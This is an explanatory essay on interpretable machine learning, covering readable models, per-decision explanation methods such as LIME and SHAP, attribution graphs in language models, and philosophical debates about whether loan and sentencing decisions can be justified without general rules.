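A model can improve without getting more yes-or-no predictions right. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the comparison on four sets of cases. In one set, 11% of defendants were arrested again for a violent crime. COMPAS and a logistic regression were both right 89% of the time, but predicting that nobody would be rearrested for a violent crime would have been right just as often. When few people have a risk above 50%, "no" is the best prediction for nearly everyone, whatever other information the model uses.

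Lin and colleagues then gave a logistic regression ten more facts about each person, including employment and drug use. Its yes-or-no accuracy hardly changed, but it became better at ranking people by risk. That matters to an agency with only enough staff to supervise the riskiest half. In one state, the half that the regression ranked riskiest included 80% of the people who later returned to prison, compared with 74% using an existing assessment tool.

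*Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* (Bansak, 2018) examined the effect of using a more complicated formula without adding more facts. Bansak gave boosted trees and logistic regression the same seven facts about the Broward County defendants, then checked their calibration, meaning whether about 30% of the people with a predicted risk of 30% went on to reoffend. The boosted trees were slightly better calibrated. A judge who detains people above some level of risk needs the probabilities to be right near that level, and a rule that only sorts people into two groups gives no probabilities.

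The newest methods are tabular foundation models, which are trained in advance on huge numbers of artificial tables and can then make predictions from a new table. In January 2025, the developers of one such model, TabPFN, reported that it beat carefully tuned boosted trees and other established methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. On TabArena, a benchmark from later that year, foundation models were also strongest on small tables, with boosted trees still competitive. Both results cover many kinds of table, so they do not imply a large gain on data like the Broward County file, where every method so far has been right about two-thirds of the time.

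Complex models seem to help most when there are many informative features, when the probabilities matter as well as the yes-or-no decision, and when effects are curved or depend on one another. Even then, a readable model may provide much of the benefit. In the hospital data, letting each feature have a curved effect closed most of the gap between logistic regression and boosted trees.

### Equally good models can disagree about a person

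Many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the "Rashomon effect", after a film in which several witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* reports an experiment that generated 350 nearly optimal logistic regressions, even with just six yes-or-no facts about the Broward County defendants, to study how much race and the other facts mattered across all the models.

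Two equally accurate models can make different decisions about many of the same people. If each is wrong about 335 people in 1,000, they could be wrong about the same 335 and never disagree, or wrong about entirely different people and disagree about 670.

Rule lists have this problem too. *Learning certifiably optimal rule lists for categorical data* describes another CORELS list for the same recidivism data, with separate rules for people aged 21–22 and 23–25 who have two or three previous offences. That list predicts that a 24-year-old with three previous offences will reoffend, while the list above predicts that he won't, because its age bracket stops at 23. His prediction depends on how somebody grouped the ages before the search began. Reading the rule that applies to him won't tell him that an equally defensible rule would have given the opposite prediction.

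### Rudin's argument and the case for accuracy

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who worked on CORELS, is optimistic about simple models because of the Rashomon effect. If a great many models fit the data well, some of them are probably simple. She argued in 2019 that anyone making a high-stakes decision should therefore look for a simple model instead of using an opaque one and explaining it afterwards. If an explanation matched the opaque model in every case, it could replace the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. When a model is secret, as with COMPAS, outsiders also cannot easily check it against its maker's description.

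The opposing argument is that a less accurate model makes more wrong decisions about people. If an opaque model is correct one more time in every hundred decisions, a hospital that uses a readable model for 10,000 patients makes 100 more mistakes. Setting aside any legal duty to give reasons, it is hard to justify those mistakes to the patients on the grounds that the decisions could be explained. People also accept expert judgments in physics and medicine that they can't follow. And a reason may seem sensible only because it is familiar, while a better predictor may look odd.

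This argument is strongest when accuracy has been measured for the decision the model will inform. The researchers in the pneumonia study measured the networks' accuracy on patients whom doctors had already treated, including asthmatic patients who had gone straight to intensive care. A hospital would have used the predictions earlier, to decide whom to admit and whom to treat at home, so nobody could say how many deaths the extra accuracy would prevent or cause. For rearrest, the short rules are already as accurate as COMPAS. Rudin's advice to look for a readable model first has little downside in either case. But a lender or hospital that looks properly may still find that the readable models are less accurate, and then it has to choose between accuracy and readability.

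### Writing the exceptions under the rule

An organisation can also keep a general rule and record its exceptions openly. Paul Compton and Bob Jansen developed a method for this called ripple-down rules, in which an expert corrects a system one case at a time. Each correction is attached to the rule that gave the wrong answer, and the system keeps the case that prompted it. With the 36% loan rule and invented applicants, three steps might go as follows:

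1. The lender starts with "refuse if debts are above 36% of income, otherwise approve". The rule correctly refuses B, whose debts are 40%.
2. The rule refuses C at 42%, and the loan officer disagrees. The system displays B's file next to C's, and the officer has to name a difference between them. She adds an exception below the refusal: "approve if savings would cover six months of payments".
3. The exception approves E, whose debts are 43% and who has the savings, but whose job ends next month. The officer adds an exception to the exception: "refuse if the income is about to stop".

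The last rule applies only to applicants who have reached the second, so adding it cannot change the decision for B or for anyone below 36%. The officer can therefore make each correction without rereading the whole rulebook. But the same restriction means that some rules have to be repeated. An applicant with debts of 30% whose job ends next month still gets a loan, because the rule about disappearing income belongs to another branch. Someone has to notice the mistake and enter the rule again in this applicant's branch.

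*Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (O'Hare, 2026) considers organisations that share a public rule but hold private evidence against it. One of its examples is a European standard for spacecraft electronics, which limits a power transistor to 80% of its rated voltage or to a safe limit found by radiation testing, whichever is lower. For a part rated at 90 volts, the first limit is 72 volts. A published test of that part found no destructive failures up to 65 volts in one operating condition, and no safe voltage in another. Often only the company that paid for such a test knows the result.

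O'Hare's method builds the public rule exactly into a small neural network. A company can add an exception only by filling in a fixed form, such as "for this part, in this condition, reject above this voltage". The company's own records must support the exception strongly enough before it can be proposed, but the company never has to share them. The exception cannot change decisions about any other part, and withdrawing it restores the earlier network exactly.

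O'Hare tested this in November 2026 on artificial data with known hidden truths. With 30 records for each company, the rule plus exceptions was right 96.6% of the time, against 91.7% for the unchanged rule. Seven alternatives, including boosted trees trained on all the companies' records together, were either less accurate or at most two points more accurate. A related learner that started without the public rule reached 84.0%, although it also differed in other ways. The general rule therefore supplied most of the accuracy, and the exceptions added 4.9 points.

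The test favoured the method, because O'Hare drew the hidden truths from the same kinds of exception the form allows. The method did worse with only ten records. The form can also make the public rule stricter but never more lenient. O'Hare concedes that a plain table of exceptions beside the written rule would make identical decisions. The table has an advantage for this purpose because people can read it.

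### When the exceptions multiply

A growing list of exceptions makes more work for someone who needs to understand the whole policy than for someone concerned with one case. With 1,000 parts and one exception for each, an engineer needs only the public rule and one line of O'Hare's table. An applicant under ripple-down rules needs only the chain of rules that her case reached. A regulator who wants to know the policy has to read all of it, and if exceptions can reverse earlier exceptions, she can't learn the effect of a line without reading the lines above it.

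Additive models also become harder to examine as they gain terms. Caruana and colleagues prefer to show every term when a model has fewer than 100, but their model for predicting hospital readmission had more than 4,000, too many for anyone to examine carefully. They instead sorted the terms separately for each patient and found that often fewer than 100 were relevant to a given patient.

Two of the patients each had a predicted risk of about 93%. For one, the six terms that raised the predicted risk most were four counts of earlier hospital stays, an antibiotic and a heart drug. For the other, they were six drugs that suggested aggressive chemotherapy. A doctor can follow either prediction, but the lists share no terms, and knowing one would not have helped her anticipate the other.

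## What can an explanation of one decision truthfully say?

The additive model's terms explained each hospital patient's 93% risk, but a neural network has no such terms. Researchers have therefore built methods that explain a single output of any model by running altered inputs through it. Four kinds are common, and each gives different information about the output.

### Four explanations of one refusal

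Applicant B earns $4,000 a month and has debts of $1,600. Suppose an opaque model refuses B, and that the model applies the 36% rule exactly, though nobody outside knows this.

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, approximates a model near one case with a weighted sum of the features. It generates made-up applicants who resemble B, runs them through the model, and fits the sum to the results, with the closest applicants counting most. The sum might show that approval becomes more likely as income rises and debts fall, which is true around B. But the result depends on how far the made-up applicants are from B. If their figures all lie within 5% of B's, the model refuses them all, and LIME gives both features a weight of zero. A weighted sum also leaves out any interaction between the features.

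Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, a method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, the players are features, and they share out the difference between this output and the average output. Feature i receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S have B's values and the others come from a comparison group. In words, φᵢ is the average change in the expected output when someone learns feature i, over all the orders in which they could learn the features.

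With applicants A to D as the comparison group and an approval counted as 1, the values are:

| Facts fixed at B's values | Approvals | v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 4 | 0.5 |
| Income | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| Debts | 2 of 4 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0 of 4 | 0 |

Income therefore gets ½ × (0.25 − 0.5) + ½ × (0 − 0.5) = −0.375, and debts get −0.125. If the comparison group contains only A and D, whom the rule approves, income and debts get −0.5 each. Both splits are correct, but the numbers mean little to B without a description of the comparison group.

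A counterfactual explanation gives a small change that would have altered the decision. The model would have approved B with debts of $1,440, or with an income of about $4,445. Both statements are exactly true of the model, and B can act on them. There are many other such changes, however, and whoever writes the explanation chooses among them. A counterfactual also holds every other fact fixed, whereas B might have to change jobs to earn more. (Whether it meets a lender's legal duty to give reasons is a separate question.)

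An anchor, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a rule with a stated range of validity. The method looks for a few conditions A such that

P( f(z) = f(x) | z meets A ) ≥ τ

where x is the applicant, z is a randomly altered applicant, f is the model and τ is the required precision, such as 0.95. "If income is at most $4,000 and debts are at least $1,600, refuse" is right every time, because those figures put debts at 40% of income or more. The anchor's coverage is the share of applicants who meet its conditions. It gives no information about anyone else, including an applicant with an income of $5,000 and debts of $2,000, whose ratio is the same as B's.

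### A rule that none of them reveals

Interactions between inputs make a decision harder to explain. Suppose a loan programme is for couples with one earner, so the model approves a couple when exactly one partner has a job. Suppose also that each partner independently has a job with probability ½.

Before anyone knows anything about a couple, the expected output is 0.5. Learning about one partner leaves it at 0.5, and learning about the other moves it to 1 or 0. The Shapley value for the first partner's job is therefore:

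- One earner, the first partner: ½ × (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 0.5) = +0.25
- Two earners: ½ × (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ × (0 − 0.5) = −0.25

The other partner's status gets the same value in each case. So the first partner's job counts in favour of one couple and against the other, and neither couple can recover the rule from its own two numbers. The other methods do no better with a single case. For LIME, the table assumes a weight of 1 for the couple itself, ½ for a couple that differs in one fact and ¼ for a couple that differs in both:

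| Method | One earner (approved) | Two earners (refused) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | Each fact +0.25 | Each fact −0.25 |
| LIME | Changing either fact lowers the output by 0.33 | Changing either fact raises it by 0.33 |
| Counterfactual | Refuse if the other partner also had a job | Approve if either partner had no job |
| Anchor | If the first works and the other doesn't, approve (covers 25%) | If both work, refuse (covers 25%) |

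LIME's weighted sum is also wrong about a nearby case. If the partners in the one-earner couple swapped places, the sum would give 0.11, but the model would still approve them.

Anchors for all four kinds of couple would together give the whole function, but collecting every anchor becomes impractical as the number of conditions grows. If a model approves whenever an odd number of ten conditions hold, an anchor has to fix all ten and covers one applicant in 1,024, and every Shapley value is +0.05 or −0.05, although the rule fits on one line. An extension of Shapley values that adds a term for each pair of features handles the couples well because it attributes the entire difference to the pair. With ten conditions, it would need a term for all ten together.

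### Choosing between methods that disagree

Two explanations of B's case emphasize different factors. Income accounts for three times as much as debts do of the difference between B's result and the average for the whole file, yet the smallest change that would get B approved is paying off $160 of debt. Both explanations are correct because they measure different things.

People who use explanation methods at work often have no principled way to handle conflicts between them. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the practitioners interviewed had encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. In an online study, 86% of responses showed practitioners either resolving conflicts arbitrarily, such as by picking a favourite method, or not knowing what to do. The paper also compares leading methods on real data and finds that they frequently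 disagree across several kinds of model and data, so an organisation that can choose its method after seeing the results can often choose its explanation.

### The same attribution from opposite models

Even when a reader knows which method produced an attribution, it may not support the conclusion that the reader wants to draw. Suppose two models estimate the chance of repayment from a single fact, the number of years in a job, and each number of years is equally common (the figures are invented):

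| Years in job | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model R | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Model F | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

When a model has only one feature, that feature's Shapley value is the model's output minus the model's average output. An applicant with three years gets a Shapley value of +0.1 from both models, but another year would help the applicant under R and hurt them under F.

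In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that this problem is general to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate curves, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own curve. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a path from a reference case to the case in question.

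For any two kinds of local behaviour, such as rising and falling, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains one model of each kind with the same attribution. No test based on the attribution can therefore beat random guessing, across the whole class, at telling the two kinds apart. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough. The proof works because the two models can take any values away from the applicant's own region, so those values can be chosen to bring the average to the required level.

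The theorem is about the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tables, including one of credit approvals, and three collections of images. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing on almost every dataset. LIME and the model's slope at the case being explained did much better on some tables, but no method did well on images.

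Part of the experimental result may come from how the attributions were used in the test. In a plain weighted sum, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average. An applicant with a below-average income therefore gets a negative Shapley value for income even if more income always helps. A reader who knows the average can correct for this, but the test for whether to raise or lower a feature used only the attribution's sign and size. Bilodeau and colleagues chose this test because others had used attributions that way. The theorem doesn't depend on this choice, since it rules out every test that uses only the attribution.

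### Asking a narrower question

None of this makes the Shapley values themselves false. Bilodeau and colleagues' own answer is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model until the answer is clear. To find out whether a model is sensitive to one feature, they try random values of it within a chosen range. A model that ignores the feature never raises a false alarm, and n runs detect a sensitive one with probability

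1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where ε is the smallest change in output that matters, δ is the width of the range, and L is the steepest slope the model can have. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs give a 92% chance of detection. For ten features changing together, they put the number of runs at roughly 20,000 for a chance above 90%, because the cost grows exponentially with the number of features. A lender can therefore check cheaply and reliably whether a higher income alone would have changed B's result. Checking every combination of twenty facts is out of reach.

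*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when features carry nearly the same information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose income and bank deposits rise and fall together, and two equally accurate models rely on different ones. A faithful ranking has to put income first for one model and deposits first for the other, so it changes when the lender retrains. A stable ranking has to misdescribe one of the models. Only leaving the two tied avoids both problems, and that makes the ranking incomplete. Telling B that "income or deposits" mattered is less specific than naming one of them, but it is more likely to remain true next year.

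### Tracing one answer inside a language model

These methods use only the model's inputs and outputs. Attribution graphs instead trace the steps in between. Anthropic's researchers used them to study how a Claude model adds 36 and 59. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to make an attribution graph for a single token of a language model's output.

They begin by training a replacement for the model's neurons. The replacement's units, also called features, are mostly inactive at any moment, and many match a concept that a person can name. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million of them. The method then runs one prompt, copies the original model's attention pattern for that prompt, and adds error terms for whatever the replacement gets wrong. After this correction, the output matches the original exactly.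 Each arrow in the graph has a strength:

effect of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The values on the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. In an invented example, if a feature for saying "Austin" receives 3 from "Texas", 2 from "say a capital" and 1 from "Dallas", its total input is 6, half of it from "Texas".

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used such a graph to study how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. To check the longer path, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and switched on features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This result is much stronger evidence than a plausible diagram because it shows that changing the intermediate step changes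 the answer.

Each graph covers only one prompt because its attention pattern and error terms come from a single run and would differ on another prompt. The graph also omits inactive features, even if their inactivity affected the answer. It shows what information attention moved, but not why attention moved it. For example, when the model correctly chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to the letter B but did not show how the model had identified the correct date.

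Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is the judgment of the people who built the method and covers only one model, so it gives only a rough idea of how often graphs work elsewhere. In May 2025, Anthropic made the method available for other models, again cautioning that the graphs only partially reveal a model's steps (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*).

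### From one prompt to many

A general account would have to combine many such graphs or avoid using prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tried the second approach by calculating the direct connections between features from the replacement model's weights. These connections are the same for every prompt, but many have no effect because they join features that are never active together. Restricting the analysis to features active in two-digit addition produced a readable general diagram, but most connections elsewhere were hard to understand. *Circuit Insights* (2025) also found that connections read from the weights do not always hold across contexts.

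Later work has mostly gone back to combining prompts. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) keeps one fact fixed, phrases it in m ways, and discards features whose effect changes direction between phrasings. It then combines each remaining feature's scores Φ as

( (1/m) Σ Φ^ρ )^(1/ρ)

A feature that scores 1 on each of four phrasings gets a combined score of 1 for any ρ. A feature that scores 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the others gets 0.25 with ρ = ½ and 2 with ρ = 2. Setting ρ = ½ therefore favors features that recur across phrasings, which are the features a general explanation needs.

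Others have automated the slow work of grouping and labelling features. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups features by what activates them and what they affect, then uses a language model to describe each group. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) present a pipeline that recovered the intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. They also annotated 1,000 graphs and had a language model flag the interesting ones. Automation makes local explanations much less work to produce, but each graph still explains only one decision, and a set of graphs supports a more general explanation only if the same steps recur across them.

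Researchers disagree about whether the same mechanisms recur across prompts, and most of the evidence comes from circuits made of larger components, such as attention heads. In a common test, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits fell into clusters. In GPT-2 the clusters depended on the order of the names, and in a Pythia model they depended on smaller changes in wording. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also reports different circuits for different templates of one task.

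Circuits that look different may still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a sequence, using common tokens for some and rare ones for others. The circuits differed, even between repeated runs on the same kind of token, but connections found with one kind of token generally worked for the others. In four of the five models, a shared core retained at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small networks that had learned two separate rules.

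In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) applied a similar standard to variants of a task that differed in syntax, complexity or subject, testing whether the circuit for one variant also worked on another. The circuits worked in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. Together, the two results suggest that swapping words in a prompt usually doesn't change the model's computation, but that restructuring the sentence or asking about a different position can.

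Rai and colleagues also show how a general account can mislead. They extracted one circuit from an equal mix of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, where 1 means the circuit fully reproduces the model's behaviour. The circuit extracted from addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, so the combined circuit was two mechanisms side by side, although its good scores did not show this.

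### Length, coverage and faithfulness

A short explanation can be broad or exact, but for a complicated model it is rarely both. "The 36% rule, right nine times in ten" is broad, and an anchor is exact within a small region. Attribution graphs allow a rough measurement of the trade-off for a single answer. Ameisen and colleagues pruned one graph to different sizes and scored how much of the influence on its important nodes the remaining features explained:

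| Nodes kept | Score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Raising the score by half takes almost nine times as many nodes. The published diagrams are smaller still, since researchers merge nodes into groups and leave out the less interesting ones. The score also doesn't measure whether the original model works the way the graph indicates. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed both the original model and the replacement, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over further layers.

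Sarkar (2022) argues in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* that the trade-off must get worse as models grow. People can absorb only so much, so a useful explanation has a maximum length, and a bigger model has to be compressed more to fit within it. Sarkar expects that some outputs of very large models will have satisfactory explanations and others will not.

Sarkar's claim rests on argument rather than measurement, and it applies better to how a model works than to what it does. Describing GPT-J's two-digit addition took a rule plus some 1,950 exceptions, whereas a larger model that made no mistakes could be described by "it returns a + b" alone. The evidence so far on models' inner workings supports Sarkar. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a feature that was active in all of a set of twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during". They found none,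 and the features became more specific as the replacement model grew.

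## Can a decision be justified if no general rule stands behind it?

An explanation of a model's output gives its causes, while a justification gives the person affected grounds to accept the decision as fair and correct. Suppose a model learned from loan officers who disliked one street and marked down everyone living there. "The model gave your address a negative weight, which it picked up from those officers" would fully explain why it refused an applicant from that street, but it would also show that the refusal was unfair. Zerilli observes in *Explaining machine learning decisions* that most research on explaining models is meant to help people judge whether a decision is justified. LIME, Shapley values and attribution graphs all describe causes. Whether they can also justify a decision depends on whether a justification has to contain a general rule.

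### A reason covers more than one case

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in "Giving Reasons", a 1995 article in the *Stanford Law Review*, that a reason is always more general than the decision it supports. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that it refused her loan because her debts are 40% of her income. This is a reason only if debts of 40% count against other applicants too, so by giving it, the lender commits itself to treating applicants with similar debts the same way.

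Other considerations can override the commitment, but the lender then has to name them. If it approves C, whose debts are 42%, B can ask why. The lender must either drop its reason or add to it, perhaps by pointing out that C's savings would cover six months of payments. This addition is also general, so the next applicant with such savings can rely on it.

Explaining a decision has a drawback, because the reason binds the person who gives it, even in cases that nobody has thought of yet. A bare "refused" creates no such commitment, and legal systems make use of this. Juries return verdicts without reasons, and the US Supreme Court usually gives none when it declines to hear an appeal. Judges who write opinions accept the commitment. The legal scholar Sherwin, commenting on Schauer's work, writes that modern judges openly make law for future cases when they explain their decisions, by announcing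 a rule or by stating reasons from which later outcomes follow.

A statement can have the form of a general rule and still commit the lender to almost nothing. "Refuse anyone who earns exactly $4,000, owes exactly $1,600 and was born on 3 May 1988" probably covers only one person. A useful reason has to apply to other people too, and its facts have to be relevant to the decision. A birthday, unlike a debt, isn't relevant to whether someone can repay a loan.

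Explanations of a single output mostly fail this test. The Shapley value of −0.125 for B's debts is true of her case, but it implies nothing about the next applicant, since the same fact can raise one applicant's score and lower another's. A lender who turns that number into "your debts were too high" makes a general claim without checking it against the model. An anchor comes closer to passing because it also covers other applicants, but it gives no reason to think the model should refuse them.

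### Judgment without rules

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy denies that good decisions need general rules behind them. His view, moral particularism, starts from the claim that a fact can be a reason for an act in one case and a reason against it, or irrelevant, in another. Having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it. But if the friend stole the book from a library, Dancy argues, the borrower has no reason, not even a weaker one, to give it back to the friend.

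Similarly, fifteen years with one employer usually counts in a loan applicant's favour, but may count against her if the employer is about to close and her skills are useless elsewhere. Dancy separates facts that favour an act from facts that determine whether other facts count and how much. A good judge sees how the facts of a case fit together, and justifies the decision by describing the case so that other people can see it the same way.

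Defenders of rules answer that a rule can include its exceptions, as in "return what you borrow, unless the lender stole it". Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argued in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that reasons can vary with context in the way Dancy describes and still follow principles. Dancy replies that the list of exceptions may never end. A trained model's list does end, because the model has a finite number of weights, but the complete list may be far too long for anyone to use.

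Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith raised a different objection. People learn to tell right from wrong by seeing a limited number of examples and then judge new cases, which they could not do if no pattern connected the cases. This objection is less of a problem for a trained network than for Dancy, because the network's weights contain whatever pattern it learned from its own limited examples, even if nobody can put that pattern into words.

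Particularism lets a judge decide without rules, but she still needs reasons, so it doesn't by itself justify a model full of interactions. If someone asks a loan officer why she approved C and refused B, she can mention C's savings. If she then hears that B's sister would guarantee the loan, she can change her mind or explain why that isn't enough. Her answers also let other people check her judgment. A model returns 0.62 for C and 0.31 for B, and the gap may reflect a real difference in risk, a mislabelled training case, or the way somebody grouped a variable before training. A language model could write a defence of the gap, but that defence might not be true.

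The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that people can't rely on someone whose next judgment they can't predict, however wise that person is. Borrowers have the same difficulty with a lender that follows no rule they could know in advance. Dancy's argument shows that the lack of a rule isn't a defect in itself, but it can't justify a distinction that nobody can defend.

### Two past cases and a third

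Common-law courts have long decided cases without a complete rule, because they have to follow earlier decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes two ways an earlier decision can matter. It can be evidence, because if a court probably decided a case correctly, the same decision is probably correct when the same facts come up again. It can also have authority, meaning that it partly constitutes the law and so can bind a later court even if that court thinks it was wrong.

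The philosopher John Horty has described this constraint exactly. On his account, a case consists of an outcome and a set of factors, each of which favours one side. Write X⁺ for the factors that favour approval in an old case and X⁻ for those that oppose it, with Y⁺ and Y⁻ for a new case. If the lender approved the old case, it must approve the new one whenever

X⁺ ⊆ Y⁺ and Y⁻ ⊆ X⁻

In words, the new applicant has every advantage the old one had and no disadvantage that the old one lacked. This is an a fortiori argument, meaning that the decision holds "all the more" in the new case. Suppose a lender treats two past decisions as precedents (the cases are invented):

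| | For approval | Against approval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | Savings, long job | High debts, short credit history, missed payment | Approved |
| Case 2 | Savings | High debts | Refused |
| Case 3 | Savings, long job | High debts | ? |

The applicant in Case 3 has both advantages from Case 1 and only one of its three disadvantages, so the lender has to approve her. Case 2 doesn't require a refusal, because the applicant in Case 2 had not held a job for long. The lender can reach this decision without assigning weights or setting a rule about how much debt is too much.

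A fourth applicant has a long job and high debts but no savings. The outcomes of Cases 1 and 2 don't settle her case, since Case 1 had savings and Case 2 had no long job, but the lender's stated reason for an earlier decision might. In the fuller version of Horty's account, a lender that gives a reason for a decision ranks that reason above all the factors on the other side. If the lender wrote that it approved Case 1 "because of the long job", it ranked a long job above high debts, a short credit history and a missed payment together. It therefore ranked a long job above high debts alone, so it must approve the fourth applicant. If it wrote "because of the savings and the long job", it may decide either way.

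A recorded reason therefore applies to more cases than the outcome alone, as Schauer's argument would suggest, and its wording determines which ones. The lender can still decide differently in a case that nobody foresaw, which lawyers call distinguishing the case. If a later applicant has long employment, high debts and a recent bankruptcy, the lender may refuse, because it never ranked long employment above a bankruptcy.

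### Training cases as precedents

Showing that the model refused, or learned from, similar applicants does not by itself justify a refusal, because similarity can give the wrong answer. Case 3 differs from Case 2 in one factor and from Case 1 in two, so a method that copies the decision in the nearest case would refuse the applicant in Case 3, even though the precedents require the lender to approve. The a fortiori argument depends on whether each difference helps or hurts the applicant, which a measure of distance does not account for.

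Training cases also lack authority, because nobody has committed to following the decisions they record. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they are evidence about the right decision, and some of that evidence is bad. A training file may contain mistakes, or two identical applicants with opposite outcomes, in which case the model learns a compromise between the two outcomes.

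The lender can provide some justification without a general rule. During training, it can require that the score never falls when income rises or debts shrink, which some boosted-tree software supports. It can also search past decisions for any refused applicant who was at least as strong in every respect as someone it approved. Both steps require people to agree on whether a higher or lower value of each factor is better, but not on a complete rule.

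However, such comparisons decide few cases when there are many factors. If each factor is a yes-or-no fact, independent of the others and evenly split, the probability that one applicant is at least as strong as another on all n factors is (3/4)ⁿ, which is 24% for five factors and 0.3% for twenty. With twenty factors and 1,000 past applicants, a new applicant would be at least as strong as only about three of them, and the lender may have refused all three. In practice, applicants who are strong on one factor tend to be strong on others, which makes comparable pairs more common.

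The method also fails where Dancy is right, because it assumes that a factor always favours the same side. A long time in a job usually favours the applicant, but fifteen years at a company about to close does not. The lender could redefine the factor as "a long job that is likely to continue", but someone would first have to notice the problem.

### Justification by track record

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it works. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should likewise judge opaque models by their carefully tested accuracy. On this view, a lender can justify refusing a loan by showing that its model has been right more often than the alternatives.

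A model's overall track record is a good justification for choosing it, but an applicant wants to know whether the model is likely to be right about someone like her. Suppose a model is right about 95% of 9,000 salaried applicants and 60% of 1,000 self-employed ones. Its overall accuracy is 91.5%, which would badly mislead a self-employed applicant. If the file contains only 20 retired farmers and the model was right about 12 of them, its true accuracy for retired farmers could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The track record is therefore weakest as evidence for local exceptions, where the lack of a rule matters most.

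A lender finds out whether the people it approves repay, but it never learns whether the people it refuses would have. A 95% repayment rate among approved applicants is therefore compatible with refusing many people who would also have repaid. The lender could find out by approving a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, but this costs money.

Even a well-measured record may not be the right kind of justification for a decision about one person. In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. There is a 50.1% chance that any given spectator did not pay, so the organisers should win a case against that spectator under a rule that favours the more probable side. Yet it seems wrong for a court to order a spectator to pay on this evidence alone. The organisers could win the same case against all 1,000, including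 the 499 who had paid.

A lender refusing a loan predicts whether the applicant will repay, while a court decides whether someone did wrong, so statistics can justify more in lending than in court. But a rejected applicant can't use the model's error rate to argue that it made a mistake about her. The lender can admit that the model is wrong about one applicant in ten without conceding that she is one of them.

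### What people are owed

Kate Vredenburgh argues in "The Right to Explanation" (2021) that people need explanations for informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's own interests to an institution and pursue one's goals within its rules. B needs to know what would get her a loan in the future, and she needs to be able to recognise a mistake in this decision and complain about it. Vredenburgh therefore argues that people have a right to rule-based explanations, which should describe both the rules that produced the decision and the purpose that justifies those rules.

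The counterfactual about paying off $160 of debt serves only part of this interest. B can act on it, but it doesn't help her judge whether the refusal was a mistake, and it may no longer be true if the lender retrains the model before she applies again. Vredenburgh's argument is about hierarchical institutions that people can't simply choose to avoid, so it applies most clearly to courts and welfare offices. B may be able to try another lender, although that won't help much if every lender buys the same score.

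Knowing the rule behind a decision may still not be enough to justify it. In "The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines" (2018), Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas distinguish models that people can't follow from models whose rules they can follow but find unintuitive. Suppose a readable model lowers the scores of loan applicants who type their names in capital letters. The rule is short and may predict default, but a refused applicant would reasonably ask what capital letters have to do with repaying a loan.

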